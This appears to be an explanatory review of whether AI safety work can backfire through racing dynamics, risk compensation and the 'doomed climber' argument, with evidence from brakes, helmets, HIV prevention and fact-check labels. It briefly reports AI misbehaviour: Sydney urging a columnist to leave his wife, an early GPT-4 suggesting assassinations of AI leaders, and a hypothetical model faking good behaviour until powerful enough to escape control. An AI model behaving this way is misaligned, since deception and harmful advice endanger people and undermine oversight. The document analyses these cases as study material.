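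At the performance boundary, further safety work lowers risk, as it did in Trammell's model of a single developer. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies care little about safety, since such companies are probably at the boundary already. Where companies are somewhat careful and stay well below the boundary, a small improvement may encourage recklessness, and only a very large one is sure to help. Safer methods can also move the boundary by leading researchers to invent more powerful systems. Companies will then offset some of the safety gain, though probably less than they would far from the boundary.

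In this model, the worst that usually happens is that the benefit of safety work is lost. Modeling Cooperation says that a safety breakthrough can raise total risk in some scenarios, but only if it makes systems safer at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. It describes both assumptions as quite restrictive and the result as "highly unlikely to apply in practice". This is the modellers' judgement of their own assumptions and is not based on measurement. In Trammell's model, a single developer can end up at greater risk without any competitor, but it values capability for its own sake rather than as a way to beat someone.

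The judgement also concerns firms that know how safe their systems are. Suppose a breakthrough raises *S* from 2 to 4 in the example, but both firms believe it has reached 8. They choose a performance of 4, and the probability of safety falls from 0.61 to 0.37. With the boundary at 3, it falls to 0.47. Overestimating *S* raises the risk directly because competition leaves the firms no margin for error.

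Jensen and colleagues model developers who divide computing power between safety and performance, and who may disagree about how much safety requires. A developer that thinks safety requires little sees less need to devote computing power to it. If one developer's estimate is much higher than its rivals', subsidising that developer's computing power typically makes the race safer overall. If its estimate is only slightly higher, the subsidy often makes the race less safe.

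### States that are holding back

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft by three of the five people who developed the tradeoff model, describes a model in which a net increase in risk occurs more easily. Two states compete to be the first to gain a decisive military or political advantage from a technology such as AI weapons. Each has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up in every period. It can wait, or it can deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. The most powerful version it can build carries the highest risk of a disaster that harms both states. A version one level below is less likely to win but safer, because the state understands it better. At level 3 a state can deploy with no risk, which gives states a reason to wait.

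A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers it by *e*, a number between 0 and 1 that Stafford and colleagues call enmity. The higher the enmity, the more risk a state will take to avoid losing.

In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is a level ahead, and the cautious version carries a 5% risk each time a state deploys it. The outcome then depends on the risk of the most powerful version. If that risk is below about 17%, both states deploy their most powerful version immediately. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can hold back. Above about 20%, both can wait, and if the state that is behind catches up, both use the cautious version.

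With the example's parameters, the race ends in disaster about 4% of the time when the most powerful version carries a 22% risk. If safety research reduces the 22% to 16%, the states stop waiting, and the race ends in disaster about 17% of the time. Even a reduction almost to 5%, the lowest value the example allows, leaves the overall risk slightly above 5%, so in this case no improvement to the most powerful version makes up for the lost restraint.

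Stafford and colleagues prove that a safety improvement can backfire in this way when neither state is ahead, if the cautious version works moderately well and carries little risk. When one state is ahead, they rely on numerical calculations over many settings. They also report the same pattern with more than two states, and when a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

The result depends on an improvement that makes the most powerful version safer but leaves the cautious version as it was, which is the kind of safety work Trammell advises against. It also requires states that are holding back. Where the model allows several outcomes, Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous one, so their figures are for rivals that have managed to settle on restraint. Rivals that haven't managed this have less restraint to give up. The sharp jumps come partly from giving each state only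 a few versions to choose from.

In the model, lowering enmity between rivals never increases the risk of disaster. But it does make safety research more likely to backfire, because friendlier rivals are more likely to be holding back their most powerful weapons. Fierce rivals may already be deploying theirs, in which case making those weapons safer helps everyone.

Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons. In 2022 they wrote that major powers had refrained from fielding these weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, and that partial advances in safety might persuade governments to field them while substantial risks remained. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety result until it reduces the danger substantially, or work on a less powerful version of the technology that states might use instead. They don't conclude that sharing safety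 research is always harmful.

The same technical advance can lower risk, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on who receives it. A technique that makes AI obey its users also gives them a better assistant for building a dangerous system. Tools for seeing how a model works internally help developers find faults, but also help them build the next model faster. Whether an advance is good for safety therefore depends on companies and governments as well as on the technical result.

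This is a reason to consider the users, but it doesn't imply that the benefits and harms cancel out. If someone believes that AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe by misunderstanding its instructions than by following bad ones, they can reasonably expect work on obedience to help on average. Research that demonstrates a danger looks more reliably useful, but its value still depends on who sees the results. A public demonstration that someone can remove a model's safeguards warns everybody, while the same finding kept private may help only the person who wants to remove them.

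### Competition without a safety breakthrough

Several recent studies of AI races focus on competitive pressure and give little attention to the effects of safety work. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

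The two-firm example above behaves similarly when more firms compete. With *n* firms, each chooses a performance of *S*(*n* − 1)/*n*. The probability that the winner's system is safe falls from 0.61 with two firms to 0.51 with three and 0.41 with ten.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, firms expect a loss but race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number. When there are fewer firms than that, extra resources can make the race safer because firms spend some of them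 on safety.

This bears on safety work only indirectly. The economists vary the number of firms and their budgets, not how well a given safety technique works. But their result shows that fear of a catastrophe may not keep a firm out of a crowded race, though it may still affect how the firm divides its money. The remedies they consider also concern the race itself and include mergers, credible promises to go slower, and a cautious public project that would lead private firms to slow down.

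In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) also study competition between states. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning.

Competition can also increase spending on safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one company that provides a language model and several competing businesses that use it, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency faces fines or damage to its reputation. A safer chatbot therefore lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from its rivals. Tsoy finds that competing businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because the businesses keep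 part of the benefit.

In Tsoy's model, safety training by the provider and by a business add together, so the provider's training can replace some of the business's own (crowding out). Businesses also sell more when accidents cost them less, which raises exposure. As an example, assume the provider charges a flat fee, production costs 20% of the highest price any customer would pay, and accidents cost another 10%. Halving the accident cost for every business then raises output by about 7%, so the number of accidents still falls by nearly half.

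Tsoy also finds that minimum safety standards raise safety investment, though strict ones reduce profits and could drive the provider out of the market. But the model covers ordinary errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The model is evidence that competition can reward safety when the business that causes an accident pays for it and customers can go elsewhere, whereas in the dangerous valley most of the loss falls on other people.

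### A race between people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how real people respond to the pressure to race. They analysed the choices of 338 online participants paired as rival companies. In every round, each participant chose between Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and also earned it more money immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units of experimental money, and tied companies shared it.

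Participants risked only their own earnings. A participant who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the participant had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30% chance of a setback.

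Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

The findings about rivalry come from post hoc analyses. The clearest is that participants tended to copy their opponents. When two companies were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

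The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a participant's own Unsafe choice, a lead slightly raised the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, since each choice depends on everything both players did earlier. The results fit the prediction in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a capable laggard will cut corners, but only weakly support it.

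The comparison between risk levels comes closest to testing risk compensation. If people fully offset changes in danger, those facing a 60% maximum should have chosen Unsafe more often than those facing 90%, but they did not. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant from the second round onwards. However, each group saw only one level of risk, and nobody told participants that a safety measure had just made their technology less dangerous.

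## Whether preventing small failures makes a later one worse

In the models discussed so far, safety work backfires because developers or states respond to it by building or deploying something more dangerous. It might also backfire by delaying a failure. If AI grows more powerful while nothing goes wrong, the first serious failure may do more damage. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne turned this idea into an argument with explicit premises in *AI Safety* (2024).

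### The doomed climber

They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. Falling now would break a few bones, but falling from much higher might kill her. Anyone who is sure of all this should refuse her the chalk.

The AI version has four premises:

1. **Certain failure.** We are sure that a safety failure will occur.
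2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison.** We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety than if we don't.
4. **Common decency.** If we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't take it.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though they think the argument works with various other definitions. The claims about power and harm are about averages, so a few lucky outcomes don't refute them. A climber who falls from a great height might land on pillows, but chalk is still a bad idea if higher falls are worse on average.

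The argument doesn't apply to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous over time. The abstract of the 2025 version in *Philosophical Studies* refers only to "certain AI safety measures". Cappelen and colleagues admit that their conclusion is highly implausible and challenge defenders of safety work to say which premise is false. They consider three kinds of reply. Optimists say that safety can improve faster than danger grows. Mitigators want to limit the damage when a failure comes, and holists look beyond the first failure to everything that follows.

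Preventing small failures can make a later one worse even if nobody holds a false belief and the developer takes no extra risks in response to the safety work. The climber may know that she will fall, and a developer may know exactly how dangerous its system is. If AI's power doubles every year whatever anyone does, and a safeguard delays the first failure from year 2 to year 5, AI will be eight times as powerful when it fails.

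### What happens after the first failure

A climber who falls has to start again from the ground, but AI developers still have their models, chips and knowledge after an accident. Unless the accident leads someone to stop or slow them, AI keeps getting more powerful and the large failure happens anyway, so withholding a safeguard that would have prevented the accident only adds a small failure to the large one.

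Cappelen and colleagues discuss a case in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first disaster will be the much larger attack on the town. But you should obviously save the village, because the other attacks will happen either way.

They answer that the future of AI isn't fixed like this. Nobody can be sure that a later catastrophe will happen whatever people do, and losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. With their numbers, lowering the chance of each later attack by only half a percentage point would save 2,150 lives on average, more than the 2,000 lost in the village.

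They also argue that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb, so considering many climbs doesn't change the conclusion. This reasoning works for a climber who returns to the ground after each fall, but not for AI if each failure leaves it as powerful as before. The argument therefore depends heavily on how likely a small failure is to prevent a large one.

### Fewer failures, less evidence

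The argument doesn't need a false sense of security, but it is stronger with one. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a scenario in which an AI system built in 2030 could destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes to stop development. By 2040 developers have built a system that can get past the old safety technology, and it destroys humanity.

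People in this scenario would be right that the safeguard worked in 2030, but they might wrongly assume that it will work on later systems. *AI Survival Stories* argues that preventing accidents has a hidden downside because it makes a ban on more capable AI less likely. The paper also acknowledges that preventing any particular accident spares people harm and may barely change the chance of a ban.

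A small calculation shows how the mistake can arise. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 20% chance of causing a serious accident each year without safeguards, or fairly benign, with a 2% chance. Safeguards prevent nine in ten of these accidents, but nobody knows whether they would prevent a much larger one.

If five years pass without an accident, someone who allows for the safeguards should still think there is a 48% chance that AI is dangerous. Someone who forgets about them will lower the estimate to 27%. The safeguards also make a warning less likely, because they reduce the chance that dangerous AI causes at least one accident in those five years from 67% to 10%. Without them, an accident would have raised the estimate to about 88%.

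Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne also point out that if AI seems safe because it has had few failures, it will attract more funding, which could lead to a catastrophe sooner.

### If failure is likely but not certain

Optimists deny that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues say optimists have to show that safety can improve faster than danger grows. Predicting fewer disasters isn't enough, they say, because the longer the wait for the next disaster, the more powerful AI will be when it happens. If there is no limit to the damage AI could do, safety has to come arbitrarily close to perfect.

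Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to keeping AI safe. The first, bottlenecking, is that every safeguard depends at some point on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a switch that cuts the power. The second, the perfection barrier, is that safety needs precision, whereas a powerful system can do great damage at random. Hitting a target a tenth of the size can be more than ten times as hard. Optimists may reply that more powerful AI will also help with safety. The third obstacle, equilibrium fluctuation, is that even if safety usually stays ahead, it will sometimes fall behind, and the later that happens, the more damage AI can do.

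These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't make failure certain. Several unreliable safeguards can be reliable together if they don't all fail for the same reason. *AI Survival Stories* itself describes humanity's chances in terms of four layers of protection. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance that humanity is destroyed is about 6%.

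Total risk also depends on how the yearly risk changes over time. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century, but if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%. Equilibrium fluctuation is a reason to doubt that the risk will fall so smoothly, though it doesn't show that the total must approach 100%.

Svarc, a critic of *AI Survival Stories*, says it doesn't give enough reason to expect extremely powerful AI to enter destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that their points lower the probability of successful alignment but don't prove that it will fail. That exchange concerns the destruction of humanity, which is much less likely than an accident that kills 10,000 people. Certainty about such an accident is easier to defend, but it gives less reason to expect humanity's destruction.

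Even a modest chance of avoiding the large failure can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a small failure now would kill 10,000 people and a large one later would kill a million. A safeguard would prevent the small failure. Without the safeguard, 10,000 people die, and the large failure follows unless the small failure leads people to end the danger, for example with a lasting ban.

If the safeguard does nothing to prevent the large failure, a million people die later. If it has a 20% chance of preventing that failure, perhaps because the same methods keep working on later systems, expected deaths fall to 800,000. The table shows which choice leads to fewer expected deaths.

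| Chance that the small failure ends the danger | Expected deaths without the safeguard | Better choice if the large failure is otherwise certain | Better choice if the safeguard gives a 20% chance of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,010,000 | Safeguard | Safeguard |
| 10% | 910,000 | No safeguard | Safeguard |
| 30% | 710,000 | No safeguard | No safeguard |
| 100% | 10,000 | No safeguard | No safeguard |

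When the large failure is otherwise certain, going without the safeguard is better if the small failure has more than a 1% chance of ending the danger. The 20% chance of avoiding the large failure raises that threshold to 21%. But if the small failure is sure to end the danger, as the climber's story suggests, the safeguard would need a 99% chance of preventing the large one to do as well.

A false sense of security has the opposite effect. If years without accidents make people so complacent that the chance of avoiding the large failure drops from 20% to 5%, expected deaths with the safeguard rise to 950,000. The threshold then falls to 6%, and going without the safeguard becomes the better choice in the 10% row.

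### Safeguards that limit the damage

Mitigators accept that a failure will happen and try to limit the harm, like putting a net under a climber. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral against a virus that an AI system is about to spread. But they doubt it would do much against a final catastrophe, because it depends on the same fallible people and devices. Undoing damage can also be harder than preventing it. Even smoothing out the ripples from a rock thrown into a pond takes very precise work, and deaths can't be undone.

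They add that mitigation could increase damage by changing when failures happen, even if the average date stays the same. Suppose the damage from a failure equals the square of the year in which it happens, so a failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. If mitigation makes the failure equally likely in year 1 and year 9, the average damage rises to 41. This is a real drawback, but mitigation is also supposed to reduce damage. If it halved the damage at every date, the average would be 20.5, which is less than the 25 without mitigation.

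Cappelen and colleagues' own example of handles fixed to the cliff weakens their argument more. The handles make climbing easier, so the climber gets higher before she falls, but she can also grab them to slow her fall. They accept that handles could be a great idea, because falls from higher up would no longer be worse on average. Some AI safeguards resemble handles more than chalk. A developer that can withdraw a model after release may feel able to release a more capable one, but it can also stop an accident early by withdrawing the model. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear how existing safety research fits their categories, so a funder can't use the argument to decide which projects to stop.

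Not all safety measures let AI become more powerful before it fails. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong page objected that it overlooks the main measure people worried about AI are calling for, a pause or halt to development. A pause would keep AI at its current level of power. This objection limits the argument but doesn't refute it, and Cappelen and colleagues themselves suggest that governments might respond to the argument by banning certain kinds of AI research or restricting hardware. Another commenter, who works on alignment methods, accepted that those methods were open to the paper's criticism.

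### Whether people heed a small failure

Allowing a small failure helps only if people respond in a way that prevents a larger one. According to *AI Survival Stories*, an accident is likely to lead to a ban only if it is large enough to alarm people, clearly caused by AI, and hard to blame on human error or on a fault that developers can easily correct. The paper mentions the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island, which injured nobody but made it harder to build nuclear reactors.

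People can also get used to harm. *AI Survival Stories* notes that car accidents kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, yet cars keep getting bigger and governments haven't systematically banned polluting devices. Small AI failures could become familiar in the same way. If developers repair each one quickly, people may conclude that the next one can be repaired too, which would increase their false sense of security rather than reduce it.

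A larger failure may teach people more than a small one, which would weaken the case for allowing small failures. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider the possibility that only the worse fall, which happens when the climber uses chalk, would persuade people to give up climbing forever. They call this somewhat naive but say they have no conclusive argument against it. If small accidents rarely change policy, preventing them removes little useful warning.

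Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, object to relying on accidents to bring about a ban. If an AI system kills a small number of people, those who profit from AI can describe it as a technical glitch. If it causes a near-existential disaster, people may no longer be able to control the technology. There may also be no serious warning, because a dangerous model could behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. In that case, people who held back safety work in the hope of a warning would have given up some protection without getting one.

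Sterri and Skjelbred also doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may prove unnecessary. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they want to use accidents when they happen, and that nothing in their proposal supports causing or allowing them. But *AI Survival Stories* suggests that people who share this aim may have reason to prefer making developers liable for accidents over requiring a licence before release, because liability is less likely to prevent accidents. That comes close to accepting more accidents in order to use them. Using an accident to improve policy doesn't require weaker safeguards, so it avoids most of the ethical problem.

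### The case of Sydney

Sydney, the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, was a much less harmful warning. In February 2023 it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Even if Sydney did some good by raising awareness, as Guest and colleagues suggest, it killed nobody, so it was far from a failure as Cappelen and colleagues use the term. It shows at most that people can learn something from a system that misbehaves while it is still too weak to do much damage.

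It is hard to tell how much they learned from Sydney. Guest and colleagues list signs that people were concerned about AI in 2023. Hundreds of AI scientists and other notable figures signed a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, and 70% of Americans agreed with it in a YouGov poll. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments including those of the United States and China recognised that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. But ChatGPT had become popular shortly before Sydney appeared, and OpenAI released GPT-4 soon afterwards, so these signs don't show how much of the concern Sydney itself caused.

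Sydney's behaviour also looked easy to correct, which made a ban less likely. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations and kept the product running. Some people may have learned that AI companies can't fully control their systems, and others that a company can fix a strange chatbot within days.

People can sometimes get a warning without a public failure. Guest and colleagues report that OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible, and later to be harmless. A tester of the early version pretended to be an anti-AI radical who wanted to slow down progress. The model suggested assassinating leaders in the field, and gave names and reasons. The later training made the public version safer. It could also have hidden how the early version behaved, but the tester published an account of it.

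## Experiments on whether protected people take more risk

The case against safety work depends on people taking more risk once they feel protected. Researchers have tested this with brakes, helmets and HIV prevention by giving protection to some people at random and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. The results differ a good deal.

### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer and usually stops sooner. Aschenbrenner and Biehl, in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, report on a trial that randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without these brakes. The trial tested risk homeostasis theory, Gerald Wilde's idea that people adjust their behaviour to return to a level of risk they accept. The theory predicts that better brakes will not reduce accidents in the long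 run, which means that *r* equals 1 in the formula for overall risk.

Accident data from 1981 to 1983 partly support his view. *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (Evans, 1998) reports that the groups with and without antilock brakes had similar crash rates overall but different types of crash. The crashes that the brakes apparently caused were less severe than the ones they prevented, so Evans, who worked for General Motors, thought the brakes had probably reduced harm. If so, the drivers gave up only part of the benefit, even though they crashed about as often.

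In 1985 and 1986 the researchers also collected data on the drivers' acceleration, behaviour and attitudes. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identify six ways drivers compensated. One was paying less attention because they felt safer, and another was overestimating their safety in certain conditions, which is a false sense of security in the strict sense. But the researchers collected these data more than a year after the accident data, so the later data can't show what caused the earlier crashes.

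If crash rates stay the same after cars get anti-lock brakes, drivers may be taking more risk, or the brakes may help less on the road than engineers expected. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, investigated the second possibility in the 1990s, after accident records showed disappointing results for cars with the brakes. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2002) summarises the investigation. On loose gravel, the brakes lengthened stopping distances by an average of 27%. Researchers also staged emergencies in which a foam model of a car suddenly moved into the driver's path. On a dry track, only about a third of drivers with anti-lock brakes pressed the pedal hard enough to activate them. On a wet track, nearly all did, and the brakes significantly reduced crashes.

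Smiley and Rochford did find riskier driving in another experiment that Mazzae and colleagues describe. Eighty people drove on a closed course. Half had anti-lock brakes and heard an explanation of their benefits, and some people in each half also practised braking hard. Drivers who had practised with anti-lock brakes went faster than drivers with ordinary brakes. Smiley and Rochford thought knowing about the brakes mattered more than practising with them. Their design can't confirm this, because everyone with anti-lock brakes heard the explanation and nobody with ordinary brakes did. People who have just heard a researcher praise a car's brakes may also drive fast to try them out.

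NHTSA wanted to know whether the same thing happened in everyday driving. Mazzae and colleagues lent cars to 12 commuters in Ohio for two months each. The anti-lock brakes worked for one month. For the other, the researchers disabled them by removing a fuse and hid every sign that the car had them. Recruiters told the commuters that the study was testing data-collection equipment and didn't mention brakes. The researchers found no significant difference between the two months in speed, acceleration, steering, following distance, lane changes or overtaking.

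Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest change. The researchers point out that their method did detect differences between younger and older drivers, but those may be much larger than any effect of the brakes. The commuters may also have given the brakes little thought, and people can hardly compensate for something they don't know they have. In a 1998 national survey by NHTSA, 18% of drivers didn't know whether their own car had anti-lock brakes, and 65% of drivers whose cars had them had received no instruction about the benefits.

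Speed may also be a poor measure of caution. In a 1994 driving-simulator experiment, higher speed limits and lower fines made people drive faster without causing more accidents. When accidents cost more, drivers had far fewer of them but drove just as fast, so their speed didn't reflect the extra care they took.

### The bicycle helmet

Gamble and Walker (2016) claim in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* that protection can make people take more risk even when they don't think of it as protection. The researchers told 80 volunteers that their eye movements would be tracked. They gave 39 of them a fake tracker attached to a bicycle helmet and the other 41 one attached to a baseball cap.

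The volunteers then played a computer game in which each press of a button inflated a balloon and earned them imaginary money. They could bank the money at any time, but if the balloon burst first, they lost what they had earned on it. Each balloon burst at a random point between 1 and 128 presses. On the balloons that didn't burst, volunteers in helmets pressed an average of 40 times and those in caps 31 times. Volunteers in helmets also scored higher on a questionnaire about thrill-seeking, but were no more or less anxious than those in caps.

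The helmet couldn't make the game any safer. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet brought safety to mind without the volunteers noticing, and so made them more willing to take risks in general. If they are right, a safeguard could make people bolder about dangers it does nothing to reduce. The University of Bath's announcement, *Helmet wearing increases risk taking and sensation seeking*, suggests that the findings might even apply to decisions on the battlefield. In their paper, Gamble and Walker are more careful, and say that someone would first have to replicate the result in real settings.

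There are two reasons to doubt such a broad conclusion. The proposed explanation comes from research on social priming, the idea that exposure to a concept can change people's behaviour without their awareness, and other laboratories have failed to reproduce several famous priming results. Gamble and Walker also didn't measure thrill-seeking before participants put the helmets on. The questionnaire measures fairly lasting preferences, so the helmet group may have contained more thrill-seekers to begin with, though a chance difference that large would be unusual.

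Taking more risk was also the better strategy in this game, where players had nothing real to lose. If every bursting point was equally likely, a player would earn the most on average by planning to press 64 times. Both groups were too cautious, but the people in helmets came closer to that number.

Experiments with actual cycling have produced different results. Fyhri and Phillips measured how fast people rode downhill with and without a helmet. People who normally wore one rode more slowly without it, but people who normally didn't rode no faster with one. Gamble and Walker suggest that the results may differ because the cyclists rode under both conditions and knew they were wearing safety equipment, whereas each volunteer in their own desk experiment wore only a helmet or only a cap. This difference in method also makes it harder to use a desk experiment to predict what people do on a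 bicycle.

Other people may respond to the helmet too. In an earlier experiment in England, Walker measured how closely about 2,500 vehicles passed a cyclist who sometimes wore a helmet, and found that drivers left 8.5 centimetres less room when he wore it. Olivier reanalysed the data and argued that the difference didn't matter for safety because drivers still left more than a metre, but Walker disagreed. If the effect is real, it resembles the dangerous valley more than ordinary risk compensation does, because the drivers took the extra risk and the cyclist bore most of it.

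### HIV prevention

Medical trials can compare people's behaviour with a direct measure of harm. Pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, is a drug that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. If PrEP leads them to stop using condoms, other sexually transmitted infections should become more common among them.

The PROUD trial in England gave PrEP to 544 men who have sex with men, half immediately and the rest after a year. Each man knew which group he was in. Three men in the immediate group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the delayed group. The two groups had similar rates of other sexually transmitted infections, although some of the men on PrEP seemed to be taking more risks. Any increase in risk-taking was far too small to cancel the drug's benefit.

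The men in this trial were already having sex without condoms, so many of them had little caution left to give up. A developer at its performance boundary also has little caution left to give up. A trial among more cautious people might find more risk compensation.

Circumcision lowers a man's risk of catching HIV from women. In a trial in Kisumu, Kenya, researchers randomly assigned young men to be circumcised either immediately or later. During the first year, both groups reported less risky sexual behaviour than before, and the circumcised men took no more risks than the others. But the men also received counselling about safer sex, and because no trial there had yet shown that circumcision worked, they had less reason to feel protected than men who have the operation today. Across 15 other studies, researchers found that circumcision didn't make men who have sex with men more likely to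 skip condoms or have several partners.

Researchers can learn little about risk compensation from many other medical trials because those trials use a placebo. When nobody knows who received the real treatment, the two groups should feel equally protected, so comparing them won't reveal whether both became more careless. To measure that effect, researchers have to vary how protected people believe they are.

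### Warnings on some false headlines

Facebook began attaching warnings to some false news stories after the 2016 US presidential election. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested how these warnings affected readers' trust in stories without them. Fact-checkers can't examine every story, so a headline without a warning may have been verified or never checked. Readers who assume it was verified will trust it too much.

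In the first experiment, 5,271 people in the United States rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw a notice on half of the false headlines saying that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the notice lowered the average rating of the false headlines that carried it from 0.220 to 0.187. But it raised the average rating of false headlines without it from 0.220 to 0.229, and of true headlines from 0.530 to 0.542. This unintended increase was small, but about a third as large as the intended decrease. The researchers asked some people in the warning group about the headlines without a notice, and 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified them.

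The second experiment used a much more visible label, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The researchers asked 1,568 people who sometimes shared political content online whether they would consider sharing each headline. Without labels, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When the researchers stamped three-quarters of the false headlines, people would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones but 36.2% of the unstamped false ones.

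The warnings still did more good than harm in this experiment, since willingness to share false headlines fell to about 21% overall. If the effects on marked and unmarked headlines stayed the same size, marking fewer than about 32% of the false headlines would increase the sharing of false news. But the effect on unmarked headlines would probably shrink if readers realised that checkers were examining fewer stories.

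Readers who reason correctly can still trust unmarked headlines far too much if they overestimate how many headlines are checked. Suppose that half of 100 headlines are true and that checkers never make mistakes. If they examine 80% of the headlines, true and false alike, they mark 40 as false. That leaves 50 true headlines and 10 false ones, so an unmarked headline has an 83% chance of being true. If they examine only 20%, they mark 10, and an unmarked headline has a 56% chance of being true. A reader who believes that checkers examine 80% when they examine 20% would therefore put the chance at 83% instead of 56%.

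In the second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues told people that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines and would leave true ones unmarked. This made it sensible to trust unmarked headlines more, and 16 of the 20 were true. The harm came from the four false ones, which also became more credible. Checkers on a real platform examine a much smaller share of what people post, so the same inference would be wrong more often there. The experiment recorded what people said they would share, not what they did share.

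A third group in the second experiment also saw the word "TRUE" on most of the true headlines. This made it clear that nobody had checked the unmarked headlines, and people were slightly less willing to share them than if there had been no labels at all. The warnings on false headlines worked about as well as before.

Partial checking of AI systems can mislead people in the same way. If a developer publishes the results of tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons but doesn't mention manipulation, readers may assume that it tested for manipulation and found nothing, when it never ran the test. The headline experiment suggests that listing untested dangers alongside the tests that the system passed would be an easy remedy. But nobody has tested whether readers of an AI safety report would respond as readers of headlines did.

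### Safety labels on AI systems

Randomized studies of whether safety assurances make people rely too much on AI are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. A suitable experiment would show some users a safety certificate, a disclaimer or a visible safeguard, keep the system's answers the same for everyone, and count how many wrong answers each group accepted.

An experiment on AI safety certificates would also have to count the correct answers that users rejected. If a certificate makes people accept more of everything, they benefit from the correct answers and lose from the wrong ones, so a rise in trust alone isn't evidence of harm. The most worrying result would be that an assurance about one danger raised trust in something unrelated. For example, a chatbot that refuses to help with weapons may still give poor medical advice, and a user who sees the refusal may trust that advice more.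 The helmet experiment suggests such an effect, but it is weak evidence about AI.

### When people respond

The table compares the main experiments by three conditions that should affect how much people compensate. The entries on gains and harm rest partly on judgement, since few of the researchers measured either.

| Experiment | Did people know they had protection? | Gain from more risk | Who would bear the harm | Did they take more risk? |
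|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich taxis | Apparently | Faster trips | Drivers, passengers and other road users | Apparently, but total harm probably fell |
| Closed course | Yes | Little | Mainly the drivers | Yes |
| Ohio commuters | Perhaps not | Faster trips | Drivers and other road users | No measurable change |
| Helmet and balloons | Not as protection | Imaginary money | Nobody | Yes |
| PrEP in England | Yes | Sex without condoms | The men and their partners | Some did, but other infections didn't increase |
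| Circumcision in Kenya | Yes, but not that it worked | Sex without condoms | The men and their partners | No |
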